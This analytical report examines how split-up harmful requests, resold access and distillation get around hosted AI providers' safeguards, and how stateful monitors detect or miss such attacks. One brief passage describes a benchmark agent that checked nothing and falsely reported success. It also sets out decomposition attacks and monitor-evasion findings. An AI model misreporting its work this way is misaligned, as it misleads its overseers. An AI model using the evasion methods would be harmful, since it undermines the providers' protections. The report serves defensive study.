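|R − R*| ≤ √(kΔ / 2)

R is the probability that the model's answers to k questions combine into something forbidden. R* is the same probability for an ideal model that has learned the data's patterns perfectly, and Δ measures how far the real model falls short of that ideal. With five questions and a Δ of 0.02, R is within about 0.22 of R*. For a better model with a Δ of 0.002, the gap is at most about 0.07.

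If the ingredients for a harmful combination are missing from the training data, R* is low, and a better model's risk must be low too. The theorem therefore doesn't show that larger models are always more dangerous. Refusal training moves a model away from the patterns in its data, so the bound is probably less informative about a commercial assistant than about a model without such training.

### Tasks that resist splitting, and the skill it takes

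The success rates in these experiments apply to tasks that researchers chose because they were suited to splitting. Kothamasu and colleagues designed every DecompBench task to be divisible, and about half of Steinberg and Gal's candidate cases passed their selection process. A 43% success rate on such a benchmark does not mean that an attacker could accomplish 43% of the harmful things people might want to do, and nobody has a representative list of those to sample from.

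Splitting a task achieves little when one part is both difficult and recognisably harmful. If C is that part, the capable model refuses it and the weak model can't do it, so getting A and B elsewhere doesn't help much. Other tasks depend on equipment, materials or physical practice that no set of answers provides. Splitting is also less useful when each step depends on close observation of the last, because the person must describe the results to the model and may reveal the purpose.

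Even when a model complies, its help may be slight. Mai, Gausen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worked with outside law enforcement experts to test 14 models on romance scams, impersonation of executives and identity theft (*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, 2026). They divided each crime into stages and wrote two versions of the questions, one stating the criminal purpose and one giving an innocent reason. The innocent version raised the average score for usable material by 0.86 points on a six-point scale. But 88.5% of all responses scored one or two, which meant a refusal or generic information.

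Both versions were split into stages, so the difference between them measures the effect of hiding the purpose more than the effect of splitting. The prompts were also fixed in advance, whereas a determined criminal would adapt them to the replies. The study is still a useful corrective to the agent benchmarks because it tested whether the answers would help someone commit the crime, and found that most would not. Models with their safety training removed gave ready-to-use material or better in 22.5% of responses, compared with 5.6% overall.

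An attacker also has to know how to divide the task. Experts wrote the divisions that Isak and Dressman used, but a model with only about 7 billion parameters could divide the biology questions for Brown and colleagues. GPT-4o, an older commercial model, divided all the DecompBench tasks, though the researchers gave it details of the simulated workplace, such as file locations and database table names, that a dishonest employee would know but an outsider might not. The attackers behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 divided their work in a similar way.

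Putting the answers together may be harder than dividing the task, because one wrong part can ruin the result. In DecompBench, 57% of GPT-5-mini's capability failures began in the last third of the sequence, after the earlier parts had gone well. An attacker without expertise may not notice such an error. In one case, the agent misread a reply from a simulated employee and passed the wrong value to every later step. It checked nothing and reported success throughout, although none of the required changes had taken place.

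## Whether a provider can tell which requests belong together

A provider could refuse the last part of a split task if it knew that the same person had already received the other parts. A stateful monitor looks for such cases by analyzing a request together with earlier ones, possibly from other accounts. Even a provider that receives every request has to work out which ones belong together.

A stateful monitor also needs a record of past requests, which was one reason Anthropic required data retention for its most capable models. According to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, the requirement led companies such as Microsoft to restrict their internal use of the models, and Anthropic dropped it less than three months after launch.

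The simplest way to group requests is by account. Brown and colleagues built a monitor of this kind for their 2025 tests of split biology questions. They first showed that a single request reveals little. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, scored 0.60 at telling parts of harmful questions from parts of acceptable ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that it always ranks the harmful part as more suspicious. Training it on examples of split questions raised the score to 0.76.

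Their monitor kept up to 30 of the most suspicious prompts from each user's history and gave them to a language model, which judged the user as a whole. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, this raised the score from 0.71 to 0.86. Keeping the most suspicious prompts worked better than keeping the most recent ones, because later prompts did not push out old evidence. The monitor still raised many more false alarms when harmful prompts made up a small share of a user's activity. It also depended on tracing all of a person's requests to one stable account, which the researchers acknowledged could fail.

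### Grouping requests by content

A provider that can't rely on accounts can group requests by their content. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that does this as requests arrive.

The test required an attack spread over many accounts, so gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, supervised several GPT-5.2 agents that each saw only their own part of a hacking exercise. The supervisor solved none of the ten hard exercises alone, but between 36.7% and 40% with the agents' help. A standard monitor, which reads one conversation at a time, caught these attacks only about a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of agent attack. GLM-5, a stronger open-weight model, solved 90% of the exercises whether it worked alone or delegated disguised parts to the hosted GPT-5.2.

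The monitor handles each new request in six steps:

1. A standard monitor reads the request and the conversation so far, and gives them a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. An embedding model turns the text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar content get similar lists.
3. The system compares this list with one summary list for each existing cluster of conversations. The request joins the closest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
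4. The cluster stores its suspicious conversations in order of their scores and removes duplicates.
5. The system decides whether to send the request for review. It does so if the request looks suspicious but not bad enough to refuse outright, or if the cluster has gathered enough suspicious material from different sessions.
6. In a review, a second language model reads the request alongside the most suspicious conversations in the cluster, then allows or refuses it.

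The fifth step combines several weak signals. Suppose the system reviews a cluster when its three highest scores total more than 1.2, and three conversations from different accounts score 0.45, 0.42 and 0.40. A monitor that acts only on scores above 0.8 would ignore all three. Their total is 1.27, so the second model reads them side by side. It is instructed to give more weight to matching evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one. The thresholds in this example are invented. The researchers tuned theirs on separate data and also required several conversations to exceed a minimum score.

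Speed matters because a provider that discovers an attack the next day has already delivered the answers. Comparing a request with each cluster's summary is much quicker than comparing it with every stored conversation, and the second model reads only a small share of requests. The monitor added negligible delay compared with a standard monitor for about 99% of the simulated traffic.

### How many attacks it caught

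Brown and colleagues hid 50 distributed attacks in recorded coding-agent and web-chat sessions, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Both monitors used GPT-4.1 mini as their judge. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests, so a caught attacker could already have received several useful answers.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
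|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful, stricter setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Standard, stricter setting | 85.0% | 9.01% |

A monitor that read across accounts caught attacks that the standard monitor missed, at the same rate of false alarms. At the stricter setting, it caught as many attacks as the standard monitor and disrupted fewer than half as many harmless conversations.

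The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier. In one comparison, the researchers' measure of the slowest detections was 25.4 harmful steps for the stateful monitor and 37.2 for a standard monitor that caught 68.3% of attacks. They counted a missed attack as if it had been detected at its end, so part of this improvement comes from missing fewer attacks.

False alarms are a bigger problem at a real provider, where harmful conversations are presumably much rarer than one in a hundred. In a stream of 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false-alarm rate of 1.47% means interrupting about 400 harmless ones. With a million harmless conversations, that rises to 14,700. The researchers report that the stateful monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this directly, because its comparisons at 10 and 100 harmless conversations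 per harmful one use different false-alarm rates.

Six people then spent two months trying to defeat the monitor, with full access to its scores and clusters. They made more than 100,000 attempts across 2,985 sessions and 1,159 user IDs. They found that the monitor sometimes split one attack across neighbouring clusters, which delayed the review, and that ambiguous conversations could stay in its memory too long and cause false alarms. The researchers changed the monitor to compare each request with several related clusters.

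In the exercise, the monitor unexpectedly also helped to catch ordinary jailbreaks, because people reused variants of the same prompt when they switched accounts. It flagged requests more often as related activity built up in other sessions. But Brown and colleagues say that stateful monitoring doesn't solve the problem, and that an attacker who works very hard to obscure a task can still complete some of it.

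*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) goes further and ignores account data. It uses one text encoder trained to place requests that serve the same harmful aim close together, even if their wording has little in common. A second encoder recognises near-repeats of earlier requests, so the system can reuse its previous decisions on them. The system blocks any other request that the first encoder places close enough to an earlier one.

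TwinGate interrupted more than 76% of harmful aims that it hadn't seen in training, while blocking less than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one set of tests, it first intervened at position 2.65 in the sequence on average, after the attacker had received between one and two answers. But the harmful aims came from safety benchmarks and the harmless requests from general collections of instructions, so probably few harmless users were asking for the same things as the attackers. That would make the two groups easier to separate.

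### The price of blocking the same request from everyone

*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, which shares its lead author with *TwinGate*, examines the harder case. It uses matched benign requests, each asking for the same function as one of the attacker's requests but for an innocent purpose. For example, an attacker might want a routine that reads a particular file format so they can combine it with other answers to do harm, while an ordinary developer might want the same routine for a billing program.

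The paper asks how well the best possible monitor could do against a split task. Its main result for a single attempt rests on these assumptions:

- The attacker gets one attempt at each part and needs every part to finish the task.
- The provider recognises exactly which function each request asks for, and knows which part of each task has the fewest matched benign requests.
- Given everything the provider can see, the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for that function.
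- Each request counts towards only one part of one task.

The second assumption favors the provider, since no real classifier is perfect. The third assumption causes the difficulty because, as with the ship table, the provider can't single out the attacker.

Suppose a task has three parts, for which honest users make 40, 10 and 25 matched requests. The provider only needs to block one part to stop the task, so it should choose the second. Blocking all 11 requests for that part, including the attacker's, always stops the task but also blocks 10 honest requests. If the provider blocks them with a probability of one half, it stops the task half the time and blocks 5 honest requests on average. Spreading the blocks over the other parts would block more honest requests for the same protection. To stop this task with probability *r*, the provider must block at least 10*r* honest requests on average.

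The same reasoning works for many tasks. Let D be the number of matched benign requests the provider must block to stop every task, found by adding up the cheapest part of each. Let B be the number it blocks on average. To stop every task with probability *r*, it needs B to be at least D × *r*, so *r* can be at most B/D. The attacker succeeds whenever the provider doesn't stop the task:

lowest attack success = max(0, 1 − B/D)

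The "max" only keeps the answer from falling below zero when the provider blocks more than it needs to. Attack success here means the attacker's chance of completing the task the provider protects least well. A provider can reach the limit by making one random choice for the whole campaign. With probability B/D, it blocks the part of every task that takes the least to block, and otherwise it blocks nothing.

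The paper tests the formula on 91 programming tasks that together need 365 functions. In the simplest version there is one matched benign request for each function, or 365 in all. Stopping a task means blocking one of these, so D is 91:

- To stop every task, B must be 91. That is 91/365, or 24.9% of the matched benign requests.
- To halve attack success, B must be 45.5, because 1 − 45.5/91 = 0.5. That is about 12.5% of the matched requests.
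- If the provider will block only 1% of them, B is 3.65 and attack success is 1 − 3.65/91, or about 96%.

The researchers then used a larger collection of 11,393 matched benign requests, with 10 to 53 for each function. Here D is 1,998, so stopping every task blocks 17.5% of the benign requests. This is a lower proportion than before because the provider can choose the function in each task that the fewest honest users want. If the provider stopped only the quarter of tasks that require blocking the fewest benign requests, it would block 2.2% of the collection.

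These percentages may sound worse than they are, because they exclude unrelated requests. If one honest request in a thousand were matched, blocking 17.5% of those would mean refusing about 175 in every million honest requests. A provider might well accept this to prevent a grave harm. The researchers prefer to count only matched requests, since adding unrelated traffic makes the share of refusals look smaller without changing who completes a task. Both figures are useful. The larger one shows the effect on people with a legitimate need for those functions, such as engineers who test their own company's security, whom the provider may particularly want to keep as customers.

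A real monitor would also make mistakes about unrelated requests, but the formula assumes it makes none. Understanding the text better can bring the monitor closer to the formula's limit but not past it. The paper proves that if the provider computes classifier scores, summaries and readings of the model's internal activity only from the same requests, they can't reveal who will combine the answers. They may help the provider recognise what a request is for, but the formula already assumes perfect recognition.

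### Why it matters which accounts belong to whom

The provider can do much better if honest users are recognisable. If the people who want a certain function keep returning through the same accounts, and the attacker's request arrives through a new one, the provider can allow the familiar accounts and block the new one. In the larger collection, this stopped every task while blocking only 0.80% of matched benign requests. When every honest user also looked new, that share rose to 17.54%, even though the requests and the attack were the same.

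Most services presumably fall between these extremes. The researchers randomly assigned honest requests to accounts in 800 ways and tested a rule that blocked newcomers, allowing it to refuse 1% of matched requests. The median attack success rate was about 80%, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 36% to 91%. A rule like this works better for a business service with long-standing customers than for one where thousands of strangers sign up each day. The honest users it wrongly blocks are mostly newcomers.

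In another test, the researchers gave a monitor the true purpose of each request, but not who would combine the answers. With one record for all traffic, the monitor stopped every task but also blocked 22.3% of matched benign requests, because it treated separate users as if they were working together. With a separate record for each account, it blocked no benign requests but stopped none of the attacks that came through accounts with no visible connection.

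An idealised defender that sees who combines the answers stops every attack, without harming honest users, by blocking the answer that would complete the task. These results are for a single attempt, and repeated attempts weaken the other defences.

Monitors can struggle to intervene at the right time even when all the requests are in one conversation. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts that included split tasks. Monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. But every configuration did poorly at raising its first alarm between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the task. A provider that could link accounts would therefore still need to improve the timing of its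 alarms.

Linking accounts is difficult because one person can hold several. Services often try to discourage this by requiring something that costs money, such as a verified phone number. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Identity Amortization*, point out that this makes each extra account expensive only if the person has to pay again each time. Using published prices for phone verification, they calculate that assuming one number per account overstates the real cost by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. But a shared phone number is also a sign that the accounts may belong together, and a provider can use it if it keeps the numbers and compares them.

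One account can also carry requests from many people, as when an integrator sends all its customers' requests through it. A monitor that treats the account as one user might flag a dangerous combination when separate customers each asked for one harmless part. If it ignores combinations within the account to avoid this error, it could miss a customer who is requesting all the parts.

### How the two results fit together

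One paper finds that reading requests across accounts catches more attacks, and the other proves that even an ideal monitor can face a steep trade-off. Both can be right because they make different assumptions about honest traffic and about what similar requests mean.

Brown and colleagues hid hacking exercises among ordinary coding and web sessions. Their monitor relies on subtle features that the parts of an attack share because they serve the same goal. If most harmless conversations lack those features, a cluster of suspicious requests from several accounts is good evidence of an attack. But the researchers didn't include many honest users who wanted the same functions as the attacker. With enough of those users, a cluster might look the same whether its requests came from one attacker, several unrelated honest users or both.

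The two papers also measure false alarms differently. The first paper's 1.47% is the share of all harmless conversations that were wrongly flagged, and most of those conversations had little to do with the attack. The second paper's 17.54% is the share wrongly flagged among the honest requests that are hardest to tell from the attacker's. A monitor could do well on the first measure and badly on the second, since hard cases may be a tiny part of its traffic.

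The second paper did test monitors based on Brown and colleagues' design and on *TwinGate*, and neither blocked any attacks at the settings used. This is weak evidence against the original systems. The version of Brown and colleagues' monitor used a judge with only 2 billion parameters, which read at most the first 400 characters of each request and, in one follow-up test, gave 2,529 of 2,533 requests the same score. The version of *TwinGate* initially read only the first 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) of requests that were typically more than 1,300 tokens long. After the researchers fixed this, it still blocked nothing within the limits they had set on false alarms.

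Those limits were 1% of matched benign requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. The best realistic monitor that stayed within both on the main test let 97.6% of attacks succeed. Small judges and clipped requests may explain part of that failure, but they don't affect the formula, which assumes perfect recognition. To avoid the trade-off, a provider would need either different information, such as reliable evidence of who controls an account, or some control over what happens to the answers.

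It is less clear how often the formula's assumptions hold in practice. The 91 tasks were synthetic, and the researchers kept only those with at least ten matched benign requests for every function. Some dangerous tasks probably include a part that hardly any honest person asks for. D is small for those tasks, because the provider can block that part while refusing few honest requests. Other tasks may consist entirely of parts that thousands of programmers ask for every week.

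*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* notes that public datasets don't reliably link accounts or show who combines answers outside the service. A provider could use its own logs to estimate how often customers return and how many ask for similar functions. But the logs wouldn't show whether three strangers had each used one answer or one person had used all three.

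## How resale and model copying carry capability past location rules

A provider may not be able to tell from its logs who is behind an account, which weakens any rule about who can be a customer. Someone barred from a hosted model can buy access from a person or company that the provider has accepted. A barred company can also save the model's outputs and train its own model on them. The provider can cut off resold access once it notices, since that access depends on its servers, but it can't cut off the newly trained model, because the owner holds the weights and can run them anywhere.

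### Rules about countries, owners and nationality

Limits by country or owner work only if the provider knows where its customers are and who owns them. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, or to companies elsewhere that Chinese firms control. According to Anthropic's September 2026 threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, the Chinese AI developer MiniMax set up a shell company with no obvious link to itself. The shell company sold access to models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but to none of MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect users' requests and the models' replies as training data. A rule about who owns more than 50% of a customer can't exclude such a company until someone traces its owners.

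The US government briefly restricted access by nationality. On 12 June 2026 it told Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for any foreign national, "whether inside or outside the United States". A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order in a letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's non-citizen employees (Fortune, 2026). It therefore barred a Canadian working in Chicago but not an American in Shanghai, the reverse of Anthropic's own rules.

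Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, arguing that the order's scope left it no choice. That argument is plausible, because a business account doesn't show the citizenship of each person whose requests go through it.

The government did not publish the order or its legal basis at the time. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. The Commerce Department fairly often uses this law to tell chip companies privately that they need a licence for particular exports to China, but an order this broad was unprecedented. Anthropic said the government was concerned about jailbreaks, or ways of getting around the models' safeguards. The company considered these jailbreaks minor and common to other models. If that was the concern, nationality was a poor measure of risk,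 since Americans can use a jailbreak as easily as foreigners can.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick dropped the licence requirement in a 30 June letter quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had added safeguards in the meantime and said it would restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

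### Resold access

Commercial proxy services resell Claude and other hosted models to customers the providers have barred. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes services that spread their traffic over many fraudulent accounts, on Anthropic's API and on other companies' clouds. When Anthropic bans one account, another takes its place. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the requests of companies gathering training data with those of unrelated customers, which made the data gathering harder to detect.

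The provider's safeguards still apply when access is resold, but the provider no longer knows who its customers are. In its September report, Anthropic describes an account that relayed messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for a state-associated laboratory to study orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus.

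Some people use a resold model without knowing it. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and presented the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot's proxy network had 5,380 fraudulent accounts. If the requests were spread evenly, each account sent fewer than six a day, which is normal for a customer. The query quotas that Shevlane suggested in 2022 would not have stopped this, because a quota applies to each account.

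Anthropic believes that one of these customers was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. The customer, who thought the model was Kimi, uploaded footage of one person from surveillance cameras in Chengdu and asked whether the person was behaving abnormally. The request reached Claude even though the country limit is meant to exclude customers like this one. Anthropic could investigate the request because it passed through Anthropic's servers, and would have learned nothing if Moonshot had really used Kimi.

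Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The country limit presumably deters other users who don't want the cost or trouble of evading it, but we can't tell how many from a count of those who got through.

To make bans more effective, Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to the organisation behind them instead of banning each one separately. It can also require identity checks when it sees signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country.

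### How distillation copies an ability

Distillation trains a new model, the student, on the outputs of the original model, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes this authorised use from adversarial distillation.

Suppose the maker of the building inspection app wants its phones to draft reports without a connection. It could proceed as follows:

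1. It sends 50,000 sets of inspectors' notes to the hosted model and saves the reports that come back.
2. It throws out reports with obvious mistakes.
3. It gives a small open-weight model each set of notes and has it predict the saved report one word at a time.
4. After each batch of predictions, training software adjusts the small model's weights so that the teacher's words become more probable.
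5. It installs the small model on the phones.

The training software measures the student's error on a report by adding up one term for each word:

error = −Σ ln p(word | notes, earlier words)

Here p is the probability the student gave to the word the teacher wrote. If the next word is "loose" and the student gave it a probability of 0.1, that word adds 2.30 to the error. If training raises the probability to 0.8, it adds only 0.22. The calculation requires the teacher's text but not its weights.

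The phones can now draft reports offline. The hosted model has never left the data centre, so the provider's cloud-only rule has not been broken, and revoking the app maker's key would not affect the phones. A no-edge rule would not cover a student model on a drone either, because it restricts only the original model's weights, and distillation puts some of the same abilities into new ones.

How much the student learns depends on its size, its earlier training and what the saved outputs cover. On a narrow task, it can come close to its teacher. Cheung's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes a paper by members of a Chinese military unit who distilled OpenAI's GPT-3.5 into smaller models for summarising computer code. They found no significant differences between the smaller models and GPT-3.5 in accuracy, completeness or concision. In another paper, an engineer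 at a state-owned electronics group describes distilling large security models to run on processors inside street cameras, where they pick out individual faces in crowds. Cheung thinks most such surveillance work used Chinese teachers, so it probably didn't evade an American provider's rules, but it still moved an ability from a large model onto an edge device.

Companies that distil leading models particularly want the models' reasoning, the intermediate steps a model writes before it answers. A student model that learns to reason better may improve at many tasks, including some not covered in the saved exchanges. Claude now returns a summary of its reasoning, which makes saved outputs less useful for training, but Anthropic reports that several companies found ways to recover the fuller version.

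### The campaigns against Claude

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax. Anthropic said it had identified the companies from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other firms. It detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

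The September report contains much larger numbers. The daily averages in the table are calculated from its totals.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges counted by Anthropic | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (also called Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
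| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The figure for Alibaba is more than five times the one Anthropic gave in June. In a letter seen by Reuters, Anthropic counted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. The two totals are compatible if traffic rose sharply afterwards. Alibaba would have needed to average at least 2.2 million exchanges a day from 6 June to the end of July, which is below the daily peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reports. Anthropic may also have traced more of the earlier traffic to Alibaba after writing the letter.

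Only part of the Claude use counted in these totals produced answers for a student model to imitate. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Alibaba also used Claude to help build its systems for developing models.

A company can obtain training data without using Claude. According to Anthropic, the training data of another Chinese company, SenseTime, included exchanges bought from data vendors. Intermediaries had logged these exchanges while passing on other people's requests. The buyer doesn't need an account, so the provider can't stop it by banning one.

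Safeguards did make a difference in one case. Zhipu tried to extract hacking skills from Claude Fable but gave up after Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, because its staff judged that those models had weaker safeguards.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June. It had also not responded to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the accusation in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. They quoted Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder".

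After American officials threatened sanctions over Moonshot's Kimi K3, the Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026) rejected the accusations of copying as lacking "any actual evidence". The ministry argued that Chinese models appear too soon after American ones, and are too good in some areas, for copying to explain them. It also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that American companies distil Chinese models too.

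The ministry's argument about timing is weak if Anthropic is right that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within a day. The complaint about a double standard is a stronger reply to accusations about distillation in general than to accusations about fraudulent accounts. But Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot verify most of its counts.

The US government supports the main accusation. In April the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, sent federal agencies a memo about "industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September three security agencies issued an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. MeriTalk reports that the advisory lists Claude and models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as targets. The agencies may have drawn on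 the American companies' evidence, so the advisory may not be independent confirmation.

It is harder to say how much the copying achieved. In a passage quoted by CyberScoop, the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Cheung, who is also critical of the practice, called it important but not decisive to China's AI industry. Training the same model with and without the teacher's outputs and comparing the results would be a better test than counting exchanges, which can't settle the disagreement.

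### What a student learns from harmless answers

Kaunismaa and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, ran a small-scale comparison of this kind to test whether a hosted model's harmless answers could make another model better at harmful tasks. They trained open-weight models, whose refusals had already been removed, on answers to harmless chemistry questions, then tested them on eight tasks concerning chemical weapons.

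Their measure is the share of a performance gap that training closes:

share recovered = (F − W) / (S − W)

W is the open-weight model's score before training and F is its score afterwards. S is the score of a frontier model without its safeguards. If W is 1, S is 3 and F is 1.8, training has recovered 0.8 points of the 2-point gap between W and S, or 40%.

After training on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B closed 38.8% of the performance gap between itself and Sonnet. A much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, closed 24.7%. Training on chemistry textbooks or on the open-weight model's own answers helped little or lowered scores, so the gain came mainly from Sonnet's answers and not just from extra training on the subject.

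Answers from a newer teacher, Claude 4 Opus, raised Llama 3.3 70B's result to 71.1%. This is still the share of the gap to the older Sonnet that was closed, so it doesn't show how close the student came to Opus. A better hosted model can therefore improve an open-weight model that has been available for some time.

The effect depended heavily on how close the harmless subject was to the harmful one. In a separate comparison, the student recovered 33.7% of the gap when trained on the closest subject, 16.9% on biology and 11.2% on inorganic chemistry. Training on openly harmful answers recovered 50.9%, so limiting the data to harmless answers from the closest subject reduced the gain by about a third.

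Stricter filtering blocked ordinary questions and did not solve the problem. A version of Claude with strong classifiers refused 99.92% of the researchers' original chemistry questions, as well as basic ones that any student might ask. The researchers still got enough harmless answers from it to recover 49.0% of the gap, about the same as the 47.2% they recovered with an unguarded model.

These percentages come from another model's comparisons of written instructions. In a sample of 120 pairs, that model preferred the same answer as human experts 88% of the time, but it missed about half of the mistakes the researchers planted. Nobody tried the instructions in a laboratory. Recovering 39% of the gap in scores therefore does not mean getting 39% of the way to a weapon.

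Anthropic's September report makes the stronger claim that distillation can pass on dangerous biological or hacking abilities even when the saved exchanges contain little about those subjects. This fits poorly with how quickly the gains shrank in Kaunismaa and colleagues' experiment. One possible explanation is that they usually trained on about 5,000 answers, while the companies collected millions of exchanges and sought out the model's reasoning. Anthropic gave no figures for its own research, so it is hard to judge how far the abilities spread.

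### How long hosting delays access

Someone who can't use a hosted model, or doesn't want a provider watching, can wait for a comparable open-weight one. Researchers measure this wait by comparing an open-weight model's release date with that of an earlier closed model that had about the same test score. In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. In cybersecurity the lag was six to seven months in October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

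Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the frontier vary with the test. In July, UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which may make their models look better than they are. An overall estimate of four months could therefore be too low for tasks unlike any published test.

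Nobody knows how much distillation shortens the lag. Open-weight developers also do their own research and learn from published work, so blocking every fraudulent account would probably lengthen the lag but not make it permanent.

Suppose a hosted model gains a new hacking skill in January. With a lag of six and a half months, people could download a model with a similar skill around mid-July. Until then, the provider can control access to the skill by refusing requests and banning users. After that, a banned user can get nearly the same skill from the open-weight model, though the hosted model may have gained others. Hosting therefore lets a provider control access to the newest abilities, but only until open-weight models catch up.

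Open-weight models in 2026 already have some dangerous abilities. Epoch AI found that GLM 5.3 could use Firefox security fixes to build working attacks before users received the update. The earlier GLM-5.2 refused none of the risky hacking and biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

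Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, concludes that because of progress in open-weight models, the debate over restricting Anthropic's strongest hacking model no longer matters. This seems premature, because a six-month delay is valuable if defenders use it to find and repair the flaws that the model would exploit. The delay is much less useful where they have nothing comparable to repair.

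The delay may matter little for autonomous weapons. A military that plans to field a weapon in three years could develop the rest of the system first and add an open-weight model later. The largest open-weight models need far more computing power than a drone can carry, but a military holding the weights could distil them into a smaller model, with no provider to object.

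## What documented misuse cases show

AI companies have published detailed accounts of people misusing their hosted models. Most of these come from Anthropic, whose September 2026 report covers operations it shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes two malicious programs, PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL, which request code from a hosted model while they run. All of these cases relied at least partly on a model running on someone else's servers, so the server operator had some chance to see the misuse and stop it.

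### Who got access and what their requests revealed

| Case | Where the model ran | Did a location rule bar the user? | Did single requests look harmful? | Where the outputs went |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese espionage campaign, 2025 | Hosted | Yes | Mostly not | Attacks on about 30 organisations |
| Russian-linked intrusions | Hosted | Probably | Some probably did | Malware, fake login pages, victims' networks |
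| Phone surveillance in Mali | Hosted for the design work; local models in the finished system | Apparently not | Some did | A system on local equipment |
| Chinese police and state security | Hosted | Yes | Some did | Reports for officials |
| Rocket guidance in Yemen | Hosted | Not stated | Many did | Guidance software and an offline simulator |
| Russian drone swarm | Hosted for the design work; a small model planned for the drones | Yes | Not stated | Circuit boards for drones |
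| Iran-linked work on US naval forces | Hosted | Yes | Some probably did | Targeting handbooks |
| Virus research platform | Hosted, partly through resellers | Yes | Some did | Grant applications and research write-ups |
| PROMPTFLUX | Hosted by Google | Not known | Yes | The malware's own code |
| PROMPTSTEAL | An open-weight model hosted by Hugging Face | Not known | Probably not | Victims' computers |

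Country limits barred most of these users, but they gained access anyway. The Russian team working on a drone swarm sent its requests through rented servers, and Iranian propagandists verified their accounts with foreign phone numbers. In the Malian case, Anthropic mentions no breach of its country limits, so the customer was probably eligible.

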